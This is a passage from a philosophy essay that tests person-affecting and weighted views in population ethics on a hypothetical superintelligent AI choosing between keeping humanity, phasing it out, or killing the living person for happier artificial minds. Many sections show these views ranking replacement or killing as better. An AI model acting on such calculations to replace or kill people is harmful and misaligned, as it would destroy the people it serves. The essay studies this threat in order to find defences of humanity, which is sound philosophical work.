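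Parfit replies with his own principle, that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This sounds very reasonable, but it implies that the AI would be wrong to choose KEEP and let humanity carry on if PHASE OUT is a much better outcome, is worse for nobody and has no other flaw. To resist this conclusion, one would have to find something wrong with PHASE OUT, such as its effect on people who want descendants.

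Narrow views may face a further problem. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) argues that they must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded version of Clare's case. Some philosophers still accept the strong principles and their implications for Clare. Their position is consistent, but basing humanity's defense on it would be risky, because a superintelligence might agree with the majority about Clare.

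### Miserable lives and happy lives

If never existing is not worse for someone who would have been happy, it is presumably not better for someone who would have been miserable. Parfit compares two outcomes. In the first, Tom has 50 years of pain, Harry has one day of pain, and Dick never exists. In the second, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain, and Harry has two. The second outcome is worse for Harry and, on a narrow view, better for nobody. If only effects on people who exist in both outcomes mattered, it would be better for Tom to exist and suffer for 50 years than for Harry to have a second day of pain.

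Almost nobody believes this, so many supporters of narrow views accept an asymmetry. They count new people's misery against an outcome but don't count new people's happiness in its favor. On this view, it would be terrible for the AI to fill the universe with suffering minds after the last human had died in peace, but neither good nor bad to fill it with happy ones.

It is hard to explain why being brought into existence could harm someone but not benefit her. If a life of suffering is bad for the person who has it, even though she would otherwise never have existed, then a happy life should be good for the person who has it in the same way. Parfit thinks it is, and calls this good an existential benefit. He says one could consistently hold that all harms and benefits require a comparison with some alternative, or that none do, but not that only benefits do.

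A common reply is that if we create someone miserable, an actual person will have a complaint against us, whereas if we fail to create someone happy, nobody exists to complain. Parfit grants that this idea has considerable force but doubts that morality is only about avoiding complaints. If we create someone happy, an actual person will have reason to be grateful. Avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but then the asymmetry is a matter of degree, and the gratitude of enough artificial minds could outweigh complaints.

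Another possible defense of the living person against the AI comes from Pummer (2024). *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* develops a view on which the reasons for and against an act depend wholly on what particular individuals could say from their own points of view. But Thornley classifies this view as soft as well as asymmetric, so it might permit KILL if the new lives were good enough.

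The asymmetry also creates a danger for humanity. Add a fourth option, END, in which the living person gets her 100 units and nobody exists after her. If all later lives would be good, END ties with KEEP and PHASE OUT, since creating those lives doesn't count in an option's favor. But any future with billions of people will include some miserable lives. On a very hard view, no number of good lives can make up for these, so the AI should prevent all later generations, human and artificial alike. Soft and hard views avoid this by letting the good new lives offset the bad ones, which makes them better choices than a very hard view for someone who wants humanity to have a future.

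### What if the people alive today could gain?

In the original table, the living person never gains from artificial minds. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers a case in which the technology that might kill existing people might also benefit them enormously. If success would raise their life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, he found that an immediate launch would increase their life expectancy overall as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success raised life expectancy only to 60, the threshold would be about 33% (1 − 40/60).

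Few people would launch at a 97% risk if they could reduce it by waiting, and Bostrom goes on to model how long to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 5% a year, his formula puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about 32%. After that, waiting would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than it would save by reducing the risk. The model doesn't count the loss of future generations, and counting it could justify a much longer wait.

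Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When he posted it online, he added that judging which timeline is best all things considered requires taking other important factors into account. He wrote in the discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he would not necessarily endorse it all things considered. He thought it worth studying as one possible component of a more complex view.

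An online critic objected that the same calculation would justify a massacre. In a note, Bostrom explains that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. So suppose a launch were certain to kill about 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, instead of having a 97% chance of killing everyone. Average life expectancy is the same either way, so the calculation justifies both. The critic expected nearly everyone to find this deal horrible. He added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, while the massacre leaves survivors who could have descendants.

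Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said there may be reasons to distinguish between killing a random part of the population and allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the totals are the same. Some people care about unequal results as well as unequal chances, which would count against the killing.

These replies are reasonable, but they rely on reasons other than the sum of welfare. A person-affecting stance like this one determines whose welfare counts, but it does not by itself give anyone a right not to be killed, so gains to some existing people can outweigh losses to others. Making the view hard would not help, because a hard view only forbids harming existing people for the sake of new ones, and the people who gain from the massacre already exist. An AI following such a view could still kill nearly everyone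 without creating any new minds.

Haggstrom (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper more broadly. He calls the passage that limits it to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as the mere output of a calculation. This seems only partly fair. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, and Bostrom was open about the restriction. But his paper ends by condensing its findings into practical advice: move quickly toward the technology, and perhaps slow down just before deploying it. A policymaker could easily take that advice without the restriction.

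Haggstrom also objects that the paper mostly measures how long and how well existing people live, although many of them, including Haggstrom, also care about future generations. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children, parents and friends, but only for those who are already alive. A narrow view could take wider concerns into account, since existing people have them, and then even PHASE OUT might be worse for someone who wanted humanity to continue.

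Haggstrom also points out that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but a surgical patient normally agrees to the risk for herself. Haggstrom asks for the informed consent of a solid majority, since requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban. The majority could still accept the risk on behalf of everyone who refused it.

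## Do wide person-affecting views forbid replacement?

Wide person-affecting views agree with narrow ones that never existing is no loss to anyone. They add that coming into existence with a good life is a benefit, so one outcome can be worse than another because it benefits people less. Parfit ended up favoring a view of this kind because it explains, in terms of what happens to people, why Clare should wait two months to conceive. It gives much less support to favoring the humans in the AI example, because the artificial beings would receive nearly all the benefits.

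### Can existing be a benefit?

An existential benefit is the good that someone receives when an act causes her to exist with a life worth living. Many people deny that such benefits exist. They argue that an outcome benefits someone only if the alternative would have been worse for her. Never existing could not have been worse for her, since there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. They conclude that coming into existence cannot benefit anyone.

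McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, agrees that never existing can't be worse for anyone, but denies that something benefits a person only if the alternative would have been worse for her. If existing were better for someone, never existing would have to be worse for her. But existing can be good for her without being better for her than never existing, as long as the good things in her life outweigh the bad.

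Parfit takes the same position and illustrates it with sport. We can judge a weightlifter by the heaviest weight he can lift, without comparing him to other weightlifters, but we can judge a team only by how it does against other teams. He thinks most good things in life are like the weightlifter's strength, in that they are good without comparison. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship isn't good merely because loneliness is worse. So a life full of friendship can be good for someone even if no alternative would have been worse for her.

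Some existential benefits are also comparative. McMahan imagines a choice between creating a person who will live to 80, creating the same person with a life that ends at 60, and creating nobody. Either life would be good for him, and the longer one would be better for him than the shorter, but neither would be better for him than never existing. Human parents are usually in Clare's position, but an AI that designs minds might face McMahan's choice constantly.

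Other philosophers accept the comparison with never existing. Arrhenius, in *Better to be than not to be?*, suggests that existing can be better for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that not coming into existence can even harm someone, in an important sense. If Holtug is right, the AI could harm artificial beings by choosing KEEP and never creating them.

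A wide view needs only the more modest claim that a good life is good for whoever has it, which is hard to deny. But it doesn't follow that we have any reason to create such lives. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) believes that we do, but concedes that most people disagree. Many more people accept that we have a reason to create a better-off individual instead of a different, less well-off one, as in Clare's case. That reason by itself favors PHASE OUT over KEEP.

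### Parfit's Wide Principle

Parfit's Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. If Clare conceives now, her child gets 40 years of life, which benefits that child less than 80 years would benefit the child she could have had by waiting. The cheap energy policy is worse than the expensive one for the same reason.

The principle also removes the cycle that troubled narrow views. Each of the three outcomes involving Tom, Dick and Harry contains one life of 80 years and one of 60, so all three are equally good. Parfit thinks it does even better in another example:

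| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 70 | 50 | never exists | never exists | 120 |
| E | never exists | 60 | 25 | never exists | 85 |
| F | never exists | never exists | 30 | 10 | 40 |

If we look only at people who exist in both outcomes, E is better than D, because Kate gains ten years, and F is better than E, because Ruth gains five. Parfit finds this ranking absurd, and most people will agree. On the Wide Principle, D is best, because Mary's 70 years outweigh both Ruth's 25 and Kate's loss of ten.

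This reasoning endangers humanity because it lets a longer life for somebody who might never have existed outweigh one person's loss. Parfit holds that existential benefits improve an outcome as much as benefits to people who exist anyway. The Wide Principle therefore ranks the three options by the same totals as the total view, with KILL first at 200,000 units, so a thoroughly person-affecting view can still favor killing everyone.

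The principle does favor humanity when the alternative is an empty future. In Parfit's case of people who live for a thousand years and have no children, the principle counts against ending history because that would be far less good for them than humanity's survival would be for very many future people. It also ranks KEEP above END, in which the living person gets her 100 units and nobody comes after her. But it gives the AI no reason to prefer human successors to happier artificial ones.

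Because the Wide Principle is about outcomes, someone who accepts it can still think the AI ought to spare the living person. Parfit imagines Jack, who is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or cause a future person to be Jane, who will live to 80, instead of Sally, who will live to 60. Parfit believes the second outcome is better, yet he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, much as parents ought to save their own child instead of several strangers' children. He also warns that if every generation favored itself in this way, people might together wreck the Earth.

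McMahan also gives special weight to an existing person's losses. He ranks four reasons concerning harms or benefits of equal size. The strongest is the reason not to harm someone whose existence doesn't depend on the act, and the weakest is the reason to confer an existential benefit. KILL does the first kind of harm to confer an existential benefit. But the benefit here is 2,000 times the size of the harm, so a ranking for equal amounts doesn't settle which reason is stronger.

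### Benefits to each and benefits to all

Parfit rejected the Wide Principle in the 1980s because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In his 2017 paper, he tries to avoid this conclusion with the Wide Dual Principle. It holds that one outcome is better than another in one way if it gives people a greater total of benefits, and better in another way if it benefits each person more.

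Suppose that either one million people could exist at well-being level 1,000, or 100 billion others could exist at level 1. The second population has 100 times the total well-being, but each person in it has only a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks the first population is better because the difference in how much each person benefits outweighs the difference in total benefit. He submitted the paper the day before he died and left no general method for weighing total benefit against benefit to each person.

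The individual part resists sacrificing good lives for a larger total, so it protects humans from replacement by crowds of barely happy minds, but not by super-beneficiaries. Replacing one human who has 100 units with ten beings who have 11 each raises the total by a tenth but cuts the benefit to each by almost nine-tenths. Replacing the human with ten super-beneficiaries who have 10,000 each multiplies the total by 1,000 and the benefit to each by 100, so both parts favor the swap.

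Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, suggests a simple way to weigh the parts when they conflict. If one outcome has twice the total and the other gives each person three times as much, the second is better, because three is more than two. When everyone in an outcome has the same level of well-being, *w*, this method ranks outcomes by

*n* × *w*²

where *n* is the number of people. The total is *n* × *w*, and the individual part contributes another *w*.

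Squaring gives super-beneficiaries much more weight. On the total view, one super-beneficiary with 10,000 units of welfare is worth as much as 100 humans with 100 units each. On Masny's version of the Wide Dual Principle, it takes 10,000 such humans to match that being, since 10,000 × 100² = 1 × 10,000². If an AI had to choose between creating 1,000 of these humans and creating the super-beneficiary, the total view would favor the humans, but the Wide Dual Principle would favor the super-beneficiary. Parfit designed the principle to protect the quality of individual lives, yet it gives humans less weight than the total view does because theirs are no longer the best lives available.

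Masny's main criticism is that the principle does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit allowed that a much greater total can outweigh a slightly greater benefit to each person, so presumably a vastly greater total can outweigh a much greater benefit to each. If the second population grows from 100 billion to ten trillion people at level 1, it has 10,000 times the total of the million people at level 1,000, while each of its members still gets a thousandth as much. If a 10,000-fold advantage in total benefit is enough to outweigh a 1,000-fold advantage in benefit to each person, the larger population is better.

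One could add a rule that a larger total never makes up for cutting each person's benefit by more than a factor of ten. Masny shows that this rule produces a cycle. A million people at level 10 would be better than 1,000 people at level 100, since the total is a hundred times larger and each person's benefit is only ten times smaller. A billion people at level 1 would be better still, for the same reason. But each of the billion is 100 times worse off than each of the original thousand, so under the rule the original population is better than the last.

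The criticism seems correct, and it means that replacing a human with enough barely happy beings can still improve the outcome. On Masny's method, the AI improves the outcome if it replaces a human who has 100 units with more than 10,000 beings who have one unit each. On the total view, more than 100 would be enough.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, defend Parfit by combining the principle with his Imprecise Lexical View, which holds that many people with a very high quality of life would be better than any number of people whose lives are in certain ways much less good. Parfit had in mind what he called the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love. This view would give us an excellent reason to reject hedonium, which might contain only pleasure. But it could count against humans if artificial minds had deeper loves and greater art than ours. Beard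 and Kaczmarek quote Parfit's hope that "future humans, or supra-humans" might achieve great goods that we cannot imagine.

The people in PHASE OUT and KILL are not equally well off, and Masny considers several ways to apply the individual part to such outcomes. On one, an outcome is individually better if some of its people are better off than everyone in the other outcome and none are worse off than anyone in it. PHASE OUT passes this test against KEEP, because the artificial beings have more than anyone in KEEP and the living person still has her 100 units. KILL fails it, because the victim gets nothing.

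The individual part then cannot rank KILL against KEEP. Masny suggests setting it aside in such cases and ranking by the total, which makes KILL better. Someone could instead say that KILL and KEEP are incomparable overall. That would stop the AI from calling the massacre an improvement, but the incomparability has little to do with the killing. The same incomparability would arise if the AI spared the living person, created the super-beneficiaries later, and added one new being whose life contained nothing good or bad.

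### Matching people across outcomes

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, deals with Clare differently. He keeps the idea that we should avoid making people worse off than they could have been, but changes who counts as the same person. He borrows the notion of a counterpart from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone in another possible world who resembles Bob in the relevant ways is a plumber. That person is Bob's counterpart.

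Meacham defines someone's peak well-being as the highest level that she or any of her counterparts would have under any available option. Her well-being counts as zero under any option where she has no counterpart. The harm an option does is the total amount by which the people who exist under it fall below their peaks. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

For each pair of outcomes, four rules determine who is whose counterpart:

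1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. People who exist before the choice have themselves as counterparts. (Strictly, the rule matches individuals whose histories up to the choice are indistinguishable.)
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. Among the matchings that remain, we use one that makes the harm as small as possible.

The third rule explains why Clare should wait. The child she would have now and the child she would have later are counterparts, so conceiving now does 40 years' worth of harm and waiting does none. The rule also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose either ten people could exist at level 100 or a vast crowd could exist at level 1. Ten members of the crowd have the happy people as counterparts, and each is 99 units worse off than their counterpart. Choosing the crowd therefore does 990 units of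 harm, and the rest of the crowd doesn't affect the comparison.

Meacham does not discuss super-beneficiaries, but his definitions have a clear implication for the original example if KILL creates 20 artificial beings, ten in each period. The living person is her own counterpart in every outcome. The later human in KEEP must have a counterpart in each of the other outcomes, and only artificial beings are available.

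| Harm done to | KEEP | PHASE OUT | KILL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The living person | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Those who come later or replace her | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |

The later human has a good life with 100 units, but her counterparts have 10,000, so her existence counts as a harm of 9,900. This one life counts as heavily as killing 99 people who each have 100 units left. PHASE OUT harms nobody and is the only permissible option. KILL is wrong, but much less wrong than KEEP, which lets humanity continue. If the AI could choose only between KEEP and KILL, it would have to choose KILL.

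The verdict against KILL also depends on who the new beings are. Suppose that KILL creates ten beings who live through both periods and get 20,000 units each. Each of the ten beings in PHASE OUT then gets 10,000 units less than their counterpart, which adds up to 100,000 units of harm. KEEP does 19,900 units of harm and KILL still does only 100, so KILL becomes obligatory. The AI would have to kill the living person to avoid harming artificial beings by creating them late.

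These results depend on the assumption that a human and an artificial being can be counterparts. Meacham allows for additional matching rules and doesn't claim that his four are the best possible, so a defender of humanity could propose that humans match only with humans. The new rule would have to take priority over the third one, because otherwise the later human would still need a counterpart and the artificial beings would be the only candidates. With that priority, KEEP and PHASE OUT do no harm, KILL does 100, and the AI may let humanity carry on.

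This repair keeps Meacham's answer about Clare, since both of her possible children are human, but it needs some justification. Meacham matches different people because we naturally compare the lives that could fill a given place, and it isn't obvious why we should compare humans only with other humans. Without the repair, his theory has another odd consequence. If the only options are KEEP and END, neither harms anyone and both are permissible. If the AI can also choose PHASE OUT, KEEP becomes wrong and END remains permissible. The option of creating super-beneficiaries would therefore make it wrong to have ordinary human descendants, even if the AI never took that option.

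Meacham accepts this kind of dependence on the available options. If we can only create someone at well-being level 5 or create nobody, he thinks either is permissible, but if we could also create the same person at level 10, he thinks choosing level 5 is wrong. That seems reasonable when the same person could have had a better life, but much less so when the better life would belong to a different kind of being, linked to the human only by the theory's calculation. Meacham also notes that his theory considers only well-being, and that one might add rights or other values to it.

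### Does anyone have a complaint?

A defender of humanity could grant that KILL would benefit people most but deny that the AI must therefore choose it. Parfit discusses a principle that would support this position, the No Complainants Claim. It holds that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. This is less extreme than the strong narrow principle about acts, because it allows that we can wrong people, perhaps including the dead, without making things worse for them.

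Like the strong narrow principle, the claim implies that KEEP isn't wrong, as long as the AI wrongs no human by choosing it, and it leaves open whether KILL is wrong. It also allows an objection to PHASE OUT, if ending humanity wrongs people who hoped for descendants.

The claim fits well with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Beings who never exist cannot reject anything, and it is natural to think we owe them nothing. But Scanlon says his theory does not cover all of morality.

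Parfit replies, as with the asymmetry, that gratitude matters too. We could avoid all complaints by doing nothing, but we can give people reasons for gratitude only by doing them good. Under KILL, one person would have a reason to complain and 20 artificial beings would have reasons to be grateful.

The point about gratitude would be too weak for Parfit to use against KEEP. We are often most grateful for things that nobody was obliged to do. Someone who receives a stranger's kidney should be grateful, but the stranger would have done nothing wrong by keeping it. The five patients who receive organs from the surgeon's victim might be grateful to be alive, but that doesn't excuse the surgeon. Gratitude may show that we have a reason to create happy beings, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to create them, let alone a duty to kill for their sake.

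Clare's case is a more serious problem for the No Complainants Claim, because her child would have no complaint if she conceived now. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for her not to wait must give up the claim or restrict it. They could say that an act can be wrong without a complainant when we are choosing which of several people to create. But then the AI might also act wrongly by choosing a human over ten super-beneficiaries. A better reply is that Clare decides which child of her own to have, whereas an AI that chooses KEEP may only be leaving other people free to have theirs.

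## How much extra weight would existing people's interests need?

Many people think creating a happy person does some good, but less than giving the same amount of well-being to someone who exists anyway. They would reject both narrow views, which give the AI no reason to create happy beings, and wide views, which count the benefits to those beings in full. On this middle position, whether the AI should spare the humans depends on how much more the humans' well-being counts.

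### McMahan's comparisons

McMahan approaches the question through a series of choices about 20 years of good life. In the simplest, if we do nothing, someone will come into existence and live to 60, but if we act, a different person will exist instead and live to 80. This is much like Clare's choice, and McMahan thinks we have a reason to act.

He then adds a future person, who will exist later whatever we do, and an existing person. Both will live to 60 unless we help them, and we can provide the extra 20 years in only one of three ways.

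| Option | Possible person | Future person | Existing person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEW | One who lives to 80 | Lives to 60 | Lives to 60 |
| LATER | A different one, who lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Lives to 60 |
| NOW | The same one as under LATER, who lives to 60 | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

Parfit would say that NEW and LATER are equally good, and he supported this with an example about two medical programs. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable the children they are carrying. The other finds women with a temporary condition that would disable any child they conceived now, and advises them to wait, so that they have different children without the disability. Each program would prevent 1,000 disabilities, and we can fund only one. Many people agree with Parfit that it doesn't matter which we choose.

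LATER and NOW also seem equally good. We know nothing about the two people except that one exists already, and McMahan thinks distance in time matters no more than distance in space. So NEW seems as good as NOW. But when McMahan compares these two directly, he would rather help the existing person, and he suspects many people would do so even if that person gained only ten years.

He therefore doubts that NEW is as good as LATER. If we choose NEW, the future person can correctly and bitterly think that LATER would have given him 20 more years and been worse for nobody. If we choose LATER, nobody has a similar reason for bitterness. McMahan suggests that a benefit provides a weaker reason when its recipient would otherwise never have existed. On this view, the future person gets the same extra weight as the existing one because he will exist whatever we do, while the later human under KEEP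 gets none because she will exist only if the AI chooses KEEP.

McMahan applies the discount to our reason to create someone, but not to how far the good things in that person's life make up for the bad. David Benatar, who thinks it is always bad to bring people into existence, denies that the good things make up for the bad at all. McMahan replies with a case in which we can give birth control to only one of two couples. The first couple's child would live for two years in constant pain. The second couple's child would live for 80 happy years, with slightly more pain in total. Benatar's view implies that we should give the birth control to the second couple, which is very hard to believe.

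In all three options, some possible person comes into existence. McMahan argues that the common view that there is no reason to create even a very happy person, when the alternative is to create nobody, is unstable. A good 80-year life is better than a good 60-year life. If the 80-year life were no better than nobody's existing, the 60-year life would be worse than nobody's existing, which is false. He concedes that the argument may fail if such comparisons are imprecise, since two outcomes can then fail to be exactly equal without either being better. But he still thinks his opponents need to explain why a benefit to a new person matters when the alternative is a smaller benefit but not when the alternative is no benefit.

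### Saving a life or creating one

If creating a good life has some value, we have to weigh it against the value of saving a life. Suppose we can either create someone who will live to 60 or save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80. Both options provide 60 years of life, and McMahan assumes that everyone would save the 20-year-old. Discounting the value of creating a life explains this choice.

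The discount works less well when we must choose between creating someone who will live to 80 and saving someone who will live only two more years. Creating the new person provides 40 times as many years, so it is better unless an existing person's years count more than 40 times as much. Another of McMahan's cases suggests a much smaller multiplier. In it, we can either ensure that a person who lives to 80 exists instead of a different person who lives to 40, or extend a future person's life from 60 to 65. If the future person's years counted more than eight times as much, we should choose his five extra years over the other 40, which McMahan finds difficult to accept.

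One could reconcile the two cases by discounting benefits to a new person twice, once because that person would otherwise never have existed and again when the alternative is to create nobody. McMahan considers this but doesn't put a number on either discount, and he points out that a large enough benefit would still outweigh competing interests.

McMahan calls his conclusion depressing. He had no real hope of solving these problems, and he thinks every complete and coherent moral theory may have intolerable implications. In 2024 he still considered a view of this kind the most plausible, but he admitted it might imply that creating enough people whose lives are barely worth living is worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living.

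### Chappell's two kinds of reason

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2016) is more comfortable with the middle position. He imagines that eating a particular apple would prevent a colony of flourishing people from appearing in a distant realm that nobody can reach, and he thinks it would be wrong to eat it. He suggests that if we usually have no duty to create happy people, this is because pregnancy and parenthood demand so much of us. That reason would not apply to an AI, which can create minds without bearing or raising children. The burden would fall on whoever needed the same resources.

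Chappell also accepts that existing people have priority. Suppose Ann's quality of life is close to zero, and we can either improve it greatly for several decades or create Ben, who would have as much well-being as Ann would gain. It seems clear that we should help Ann. One explanation is that we should give greater weight to people who exist, or will exist, independently of our choice. Another is that Ann is badly off. Chappell tests this by replacing Ann with Annabelle, who is already very well off, and finds it less clear that we should help Annabelle instead of creating Ben. An AI deciding whether to give healthy, prosperous people another thousand years would face a choice more like the one involving Annabelle than the one involving Ann.

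On Chappell's view, we have an impersonal reason to bring about any good life and an additional, person-directed reason to help someone who exists anyway. Both apply when we save a life, but only the impersonal one applies when we create one. Chappell tentatively suggests that the impersonal reason makes up about half of our reason to save a life, though he could easily be persuaded of anything from a fifth to four-fifths. On that estimate, existing people's well-being would count about twice as much as that of possible beings, and at the low end of his range, five times as much.

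Chappell also says that these weak reasons to bring people into existence add up. The future could contain so many people that together the reasons would amount to an overwhelmingly strong reason to prevent human extinction. He regards this as an advantage of his view. But adding up reasons in the same way would give an AI an overwhelmingly strong reason to replace us if it could create enough happier beings.

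### The weight in the three-option example

If we multiply existing people's well-being by *w* and leave everyone else's unchanged, KEEP is worth 100*w* + 100, PHASE OUT is worth 100*w* + 100,000, and KILL is worth 200,000.

| Option | *w* = 5 | *w* = 1,000 | *w* = 1,999 | *w* = 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | 600 | 100,100 | 200,000 | 300,100 |
| PHASE OUT | 100,500 | 200,000 | 299,900 | 400,000 |
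| KILL | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

PHASE OUT is better than KILL when *w* is above 1,000, and KEEP is better than KILL when *w* is above 1,999. KEEP scores 99,900 less than PHASE OUT whatever *w* is, because the living person gets 100 units under both.

A weight of 1,000 is far above anything Chappell suggests. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues for a low weight using Parfit's two medical programs, one that treats pregnant women and one that advises women before they conceive. If treatment would prevent only half as many disabilities as advice, Beckstead finds it hard to believe that treatment could still be better, which implies a weight of no more than 2. He also imagines a disease that will harm either people alive now or a larger number of future people, whose identities depend on our choice. A weight of 1,000 would imply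 that we should let 999 future people fall ill to protect one person alive today.

However, in both of Beckstead's cases the possible people will be replaced by others if we choose differently, and McMahan's double discount would allow a higher weight when the alternative is to create nobody. The choice between PHASE OUT and KILL is like this, since KILL adds ten more artificial beings. A weight of 1,000 would mean that extending an existing person's life by one month is slightly better than creating someone who will live happily for 80 years, or 960 months, and plenty of people would accept that. So a supporter of the middle position can oppose KILL in this small example, though she needs a much higher weight than most of its defenders have in mind.

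### Eight billion people against 10⁴⁵

The numbers could be much less favorable to humans than in the example. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives several estimates of how many people could live in the future, taken from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. The largest is for a civilization of digital minds that spreads across the Milky Way. It could support 10³⁴ lives per century for 10¹¹ centuries, or 10⁴⁵ in all.

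If an AI had to choose between those lives and the remaining lives of 8 billion existing people, and each life was equally good, it would favor the existing people only if

*w* > 10⁴⁵ / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10³⁵

Doubts about the estimate make little difference. If the AI saw only a 0.01% chance of achieving such a future, the expected number of lives would still be 10⁴¹, and the weight would have to exceed 10³¹. Giving existing people 35 times as many years, as in Bostrom's example of 1,400-year lives, would lower the required weight only to about 4 × 10³³, even if every extra year counted in full.

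The required weight depends mainly on what the AI would have to give up, so it could be much smaller if the choice were less stark. Suppose the AI could fill the rest of the galaxy with digital minds and leave the Earth to existing people for a century. On the same estimates, the Earth could support 10¹⁴ digital lives in that time, so sparing the humans would be worthwhile if *w* was above 12,500, which is still a large weight.

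In the stark case, no ordinary weight would be enough to favor existing people. If their well-being counted 10³⁵ times as much as that of new people, it would be better to extend an existing person's life by a trillionth of a trillionth of a second than to create a person who would live happily for 80 years. Anyone who accepts this might as well give existing people absolute priority.

### Absolute priority

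If existing people's interests have absolute priority, the AI considers possible beings only to break ties between options that are equally good for existing people. It would therefore reject KILL, however many artificial beings would benefit, but would still prefer PHASE OUT to KEEP.

The drawback is that existing people's most trivial interests also come first, as in Thornley's example of the scratched finger. On this view, if you would enjoy Chappell's apple even slightly, and nobody else who exists would be affected, you should eat it even though that prevents the colony.

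In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) identifies a more theoretical problem with the claim that benefits to future people, whose identities depend on our choice, can never outweigh benefits to present people. In a simplified case, one person exists now and two others will exist later.

| Outcome | Present person | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great present | Great | Okay | Okay | never exists | never exists |
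| Great future | Okay | never exists | never exists | Great | Great |
| Mixed | Great | Great | Okay | never exists | never exists |

The mixed outcome is better than the great present, because the same people exist in both and Ana does better. Like the mixed outcome, the great future contains two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who has which life, these two outcomes are equally good, so the great future is also better than the great present.

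Supporters of absolute priority will reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson therefore gives a second argument that does not depend on denying this. It requires only that outcomes with the same number of people are comparable, that "better than" is transitive, and that if the same people exist in two outcomes, the one where some are better off and none are worse off is better. Rejecting any of these would make a view less plausible. But his arguments are about which outcomes are better, and a defender of humanity could hold that the AI ought to put existing people first even when this makes the outcome worse. She would then need to explain why, and she could not do so by appealing to which outcomes are better.

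### A ceiling on the value of new lives

One could cap the total value that new lives can add instead of raising the value of existing people's lives without limit. If the cap is 50,000 units in the three-option example, KILL is worth 50,000, PHASE OUT is worth 50,100, and KEEP is worth 200. The artificial beings reach the cap whether or not the AI kills anyone, so killing the living person adds no value and loses the 100 units from her life.

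This result is attractive because it protects her without giving her any extra weight, but it depends on the AI being able to reach the ceiling without killing her. If PHASE OUT is unavailable, KEEP is better than KILL only if the ceiling is below 200 units, which means that all the lives that could ever follow hers would be worth less than twice what she has left. For KEEP to be as good as PHASE OUT, the ceiling could be no higher than 100, the amount the later human gets.

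A ceiling also makes the value of our descendants' lives depend on lives elsewhere. If it applies to happy lives everywhere, and a distant civilization has already reached it, then creating happy future generations on Earth adds no value. Beckstead instead assumes that the value of what happens in one period doesn't depend on what happens in others, and argues that views on which extra lives have diminishing value face extreme difficulties.

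Risk raises another problem. Suppose the ceiling is a million units, and the AI has a plan that is certain to produce 999,000. A second plan would make every one of the same beings a billion times better off, but has a 0.2% chance of producing nothing. The AI should reject the second plan, which is worth only 998,000 because almost all of the improvement is above the ceiling. Wilkinson calls this timidity and thinks it absurd to pass up unlimited gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. People who worry about a reckless superintelligence may welcome such caution, but presumably less so if the AI refused for the same reason to cure a disease in all future generations.

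If the value of happiness is capped, the badness of suffering could be capped too. If only happiness is capped, any sufficiently large future with a small, steady proportion of miserable lives is bad overall, and the AI should prevent it. If both are capped, then once there is enough suffering, creating more miserable beings makes things no worse.

### Refusing to add up small claims

Most people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, because they refuse to add up small claims against a much larger one. This reasoning doesn't help a defender of humanity against 10⁴⁵ possible beings, whose claims, if they have any, aren't small. Under KILL, the living person loses 100 units and each artificial being gets 10,000. Each artificial being would then have a larger claim than she does, so the AI could side with them without adding anything up. If the new lives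 are only as good as hers, the claims are equal, and most people who refuse to add up headaches still think we should save five lives instead of one.

Limits on adding claims together can help if we combine them with extra weight for existing people. Suppose we ignore any claim that is less than a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. If existing people's well-being counts 11 times as much, a possible being's claim to an equally good life is too weak to count, and even 10⁴⁵ such claims can't outweigh one existing person's life. The weight has to be above 1,000 to exclude the artificial beings in the example, who would each gain 100 times as much as the living person would lose.

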